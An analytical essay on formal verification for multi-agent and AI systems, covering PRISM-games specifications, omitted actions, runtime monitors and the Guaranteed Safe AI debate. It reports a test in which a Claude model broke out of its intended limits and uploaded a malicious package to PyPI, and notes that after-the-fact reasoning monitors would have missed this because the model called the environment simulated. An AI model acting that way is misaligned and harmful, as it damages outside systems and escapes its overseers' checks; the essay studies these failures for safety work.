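Research on reinforcement learning comes closer to a game between existing policies. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train several agents together in games with transition probabilities unknown to the agents. Each agent has its own goal, such as reaching a target without a collision before the episode ends. A small automaton tracks progress towards the goal and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has achieved it, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. The reward is reversed for an agent whose goal is to make an event unlikely.

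After training, the researchers fix all the policies and estimate each agent's success probability from 1,000 new episodes, which gives a margin of error of about 0.043 at 95% confidence. They report results for the best-performing agent in each of eight games. The estimate was above 0.9 in six games, 0.817 in a harvesting game and 0.503 in a coin-collecting game. The harvesting agent's target was 0.8, but its confidence interval extends down to 0.774, so the test does not establish that the agent met the target.

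Adalat and colleagues also test whether the policies are close to an equilibrium. For each agent in turn, they freeze the other agents' policies, continue training that agent and measure any improvement, then total the results. A large total shows that at least one agent can gain by deviating, but a small total may mean only that the extra training failed to find a better policy. They say that the score does not certify an equilibrium.

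The pursuit game shows that the score can be badly misleading. In this game, a guard tries to catch an intruder, and the target probability of success is 0.3. A direct calculation from the game's transition probabilities shows that a guard who plays optimally can guarantee only about 0.13. It also shows that no equilibrium within the chosen tolerance of 0.05 reaches the target, so more training cannot produce one that does. In the reported result, the score was 0.000 even though the policies were not an equilibrium within that tolerance. The intruder escaped in practically every episode, leaving the guard with a success probability close to 0, when it could have secured about 0.13 by changing its policy.

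## From a verified property to a claim about real agents

Suppose PRISM-games computes that a robot can deliver a package with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other robots do. To conclude that the robot in the building will be this reliable, an engineer needs five premises:

1. The formula means what the engineer intended.
2. The model contains every relevant state and action, and gives each player only the information it really has.
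3. The transition probabilities are right, or lie within the model's intervals.
4. The solver's answer is right.
5. The deployed robot follows the verified strategy.

If one of these assumptions is false, the robot may still be reliable, but the computation no longer shows that it is. Interval models can account for uncertain probabilities, and two-sided bounds can account for solver error. PRISM offers much less help with a badly chosen formula, a missing action or a robot that has changed since the check.

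### Harm on the way to the goal

A hospital robot can carry medicine through a busy corridor or a quiet one. In the busy corridor it arrives 99% of the time, but in 20% of runs it knocks somebody over just as it arrives. In the quiet corridor it never hits anybody, but it gets stuck 5% of the time.

```
mdp

module robot
  s   : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 = choosing, 1 = delivered, 2 = stuck
  hit : bool init false;    // has the robot hit somebody?

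  [busy]  s=0 -> 0.79 : (s'=1) + 0.2 : (s'=1)&(hit'=true) + 0.01 : (s'=2);
  [quiet] s=0 -> 0.95 : (s'=1) + 0.05 : (s'=2);
  []      s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The obvious query is the highest probability of delivery, `Pmax=? [ F s=1 ]`. The answer is 0.99, and the strategy is to take the busy corridor, because a run in which the robot hurts somebody and then delivers the medicine satisfies the formula. In a 2024 seminar talk on PRISM-games, Parker gives a standard form for goals with a danger on the way, `!hazard U goal`, but here it makes no difference:

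| Path formula | Busy corridor | Quiet corridor | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F s=1` | 0.99 | 0.95 | busy |
| `!hit U s=1` | 0.99 | 0.95 | busy |
| `F (s=1 & !hit)` | 0.79 | 0.95 | quiet |

The until formula requires `!hit` only in the states before the delivery, and this model records the collision and the delivery in the same step. The last formula requires a state in which the robot has delivered the medicine without hitting anybody.

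Such a mistake matters more when the tool also constructs the strategy. If the hospital had already chosen the quiet corridor, the faulty formula would give 0.95 and the mistake would do no harm. If the tool makes the choice, it selects the busy corridor for a gain of 0.04. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general problem, known as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure. The paper concludes that a specification for a system with strong planning abilities may have to be highly accurate.

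Formulas are short and explicit, so people can look for mistakes in them before deploying the robot. For example, once the busy-corridor strategy is fixed, the query `P=? [ F hit ]` returns 0.2, an alarming probability of hitting someone. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI systems to generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. The second and third formulas in the table differ only on runs in which the robot hits somebody as it arrives, and anyone shown such a run can tell which formula is wrong. A designer can also choose a stricter condition that is easier to state, such as never entering a corridor with people in it, and accept some loss of performance.

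These checks find only harms that the model records. If the modeller had left out `hit`, nobody could have written a formula about the collisions. If a language model writes the formula, it may also get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The rate for rPATL could be quite different, but a person should still read the formula.

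### Actions outside the model

In rPATL, "whatever the other players do" covers every strategy those players could build from the actions in the model, but not strategies that use actions the modeller left out.

Suppose a radio user sends on one of two channels while an attacker jams one of them. The user guarantees a success probability of 1/2 per attempt by picking each channel with probability 1/2. If the real attacker can jam both channels at once, the true guarantee is 0. The computation was correct for the model, but the model omitted an action that the real attacker can take.

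*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives an example from real hardware. According to a computer's circuit diagram, a program may be unable to change a protected memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the protected cell without the program writing to it.

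In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable, and in one test Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. A formal model of the tests as intended would have included no action that reached PyPI. A proof based on that model that the agent could not harm outside systems would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false for the real test.

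A modeller can guard against some omissions by giving opponents more power than they probably have. An extra action for an opponent can lower the coalition's value but never raise it, so the guarantee still holds if the opponent turns out to be weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict. The model allows each person a set of behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and the property must hold for all of them.

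Extra caution can make a guarantee useless, as with an attacker who can always jam both channels. But giving the attacker a limited amount of extra power may lower the guarantee only slightly. If the user has ten attempts to get one message through, choosing channels at random guarantees success with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. If the attacker can also jam both channels in up to three of those attempts, the guarantee falls to 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 0.992.

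This works for surprises that the modeller can at least describe. For the rest, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. If it goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, it stays right for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They apply this to a property that is certain to hold in the model. If the property holds in the model only with probability *p*, the probability in reality is still at least

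*p* + (1 − ε)ⁿ − 1.

With *p* = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, this gives about 0.85 for 100 steps, but only 0.32 for 1,000. This is a good reason to follow another of their suggestions and deploy a system for a limited period, then shut it down safely unless it passes a new verification. Choosing ε is difficult because there is little basis for estimating how often something nobody has thought of will happen.

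### When the deployed agent changes

A strategy stored as a table of actions stays the same until somebody replaces it, but a trained agent can behave differently whenever its developers retrain it, edit its prompt or switch to a newer model. The old verification result then does not carry over.

Anthropic's experiments after the incidents indicate how large such differences can be. In a simulated test based on the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Context also mattered. When researchers reran parts of another incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often.

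A change can also be hard to detect from any single action. Suppose the radio user's verified strategy picks each channel half the time, but after an update the agent picks channel 1 with probability 0.9. An attacker who knows this will jam channel 1, and the user's guarantee drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The verified strategy could have made every choice the agent makes, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time would find nothing wrong. Counting the choices would reveal the change fairly quickly. In 20 choices, the verified strategy has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking channel 1 at least 18 times, while the updated agent has about a two-thirds chance.

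An outsider may not know whether a proof is about the right system. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) asks how the buyer of a machine could confirm that its circuits match those in the proof, with no defects or hidden back doors. The user of a chatbot on somebody else's server has nothing to inspect. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme on formal guarantees, Ammann accepts that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question. Ammann points to work on secure hardware, supply chains and cryptographic proofs, but says it needs further development for this purpose.

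One way round the problem is to stop relying on the agent to follow the strategy. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, in which the guarantee covers the combination. In a game model, an engineer could build such a system as follows:

1. Compute the states where `<<robot>> P>=1 [ G !"hazard" ]` holds. From these, the backup controller can avoid the hazard forever, whatever the other players do.
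2. Before each move, check every next state that the main controller's action could lead to.
3. If they are all in the computed set, allow the action. Otherwise, use the backup controller's action.

The main controller can then be any neural network. Retraining it does not affect the safety guarantee, but it can affect whether the robot completes its task, since the monitor only keeps the robot away from the hazard. If the guaranteed probability of safety is below 1, the monitor must also track the risk already taken, for example with numbers like those in Baier and colleagues' strategy certificates.

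The computed set of states still depends on the model, so the system should also check at run time that the model's assumptions hold. If the model rules out breakdowns on the long route, a single breakdown proves it wrong. But if that route now works 40% of the time instead of 50%, it may take a couple of hundred attempts to be reasonably sure of the change. The system also needs a safe response when a check fails. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car, and propose a backup that meets a more limited safety specification under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

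Run-time checks may come too late, because the first sign of a missing action can be the harm itself. They can also fail if they depend on the agent's own account of events. Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because the model had described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

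### Which guarantees combine

Real systems often contain several agents whose designers verified them separately. Suppose robots A and B each have a strategy that reaches its own goal with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other robot does. That includes the case in which the other robot follows its own verified strategy, so both guarantees hold at the same time. Each robot fails with probability at most 0.05, and therefore

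P(both succeed) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90.

If each robot succeeds with probability at least 0.95, both succeed with probability at least 0.9, even if their failures are not independent. This bound allows for the worst case, in which the two robots never fail in the same run. If the failures were independent, the bound would rise to 0.95², or 0.9025. Both guarantees must come from the same model, or from models that each include everything the other robot can do. If the strategies are randomised, each robot must also keep its current random choices hidden from the other.

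The combined guarantee weakens as the number of robots grows. With ten robots at 0.95 each, the probability that all succeed is at least 0.5, and with twenty the bound is 0. Twenty robots would each need 0.995 for a combined guarantee of 0.90. The same arithmetic applies to the five premises: an engineer who is 95% sure of each can be at least 75% sure that all five are true.

Equilibrium results do not combine in this way, because separate designers may rely on different equilibria, as the two radio users' designers could. Suppose robots A and B meet in a corridor and pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but otherwise collide. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria in which each robot passes with probability 1. If A's designer verifies the first and B's designer verifies the second, A keeps left and B keeps right, so they are certain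 to collide even though both results are correct.

The worst-case analysis is less impressive but safer to rely on. By choosing a side at random, each robot can guarantee a probability of 1/2 of passing, whatever the other does. To rely on the equilibrium probability instead, the designers must agree on one equilibrium and make sure every deployed robot follows its part.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

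Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems. Their "Guaranteed Safe AI" approach uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification. They mention limits on reachability probabilities as one form of specification, so checking a robot in PRISM is a small-scale version of the same idea. They argue that tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical AI, but recommend investing in a range of methods, including testing.

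In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro made the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They expected this path to become technically feasible soon. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro describe that proposal as one strategy within the broader Guaranteed Safe AI family.

Dickson objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that bugs would not make the program fail, not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Predicting whether a new DNA sequence could harm people would be far harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell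 simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose both narrow and ambitious checks on DNA synthesis. One example is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could work from a list, without any model of the human body. Another is a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. A reader of Dickson's essay replied that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one made, but this reply overlooks the second example. Dickson's objection is convincing against the second example but much weaker against the first. Dickson also describes supporters as mostly seeking failure rates of zero, although the 2024 proposal explicitly allows bounds above zero.

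Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on analysing the threats directly. The talk also argues that even small language models have far too many parameters to verify. This matters less if the verifier checks each output instead of the network, which the 2024 proposal allows.

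Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. This works for known uncertainties, such as a wheel's slip rate that is known to lie within an interval, but not for an action missing from the model.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably could be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to model. But even if such a system can predict the world, its knowledge may be stored in a neural network in a form that people can't inspect and a verifier can't use.

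Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when the model is small enough for people to review, as with two radio channels and a jammer. However, testing the real system can reveal an action that nobody thought to model.

The British programme that Dalrymple led until 2026, and that Ammann now directs, has since changed direction. It is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One of its original aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, saying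 rapid AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

Progress in AI also led the programme to cancel its machine-learning strand and move £18 million into general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The main application is now cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

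This brings the programme closer to what its critics recommended. Dickson had argued for continuing to verify code, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. The approach also has a good precedent. In an earlier American programme, verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by security testers. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and does not say that modelling the physical world proved impossible. Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and robots among people as possible later applications.

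Ammann also writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Hatfield-Dodds makes much the same point as a criticism. The programme's answer is to build tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and to check at run time whether observations still fit the model.

Dalrymple has also become less worried about the danger the proposal was meant to address. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple lowered an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and found current models more aligned than expected. This affects how urgent formal guarantees are, but not whether they are possible.
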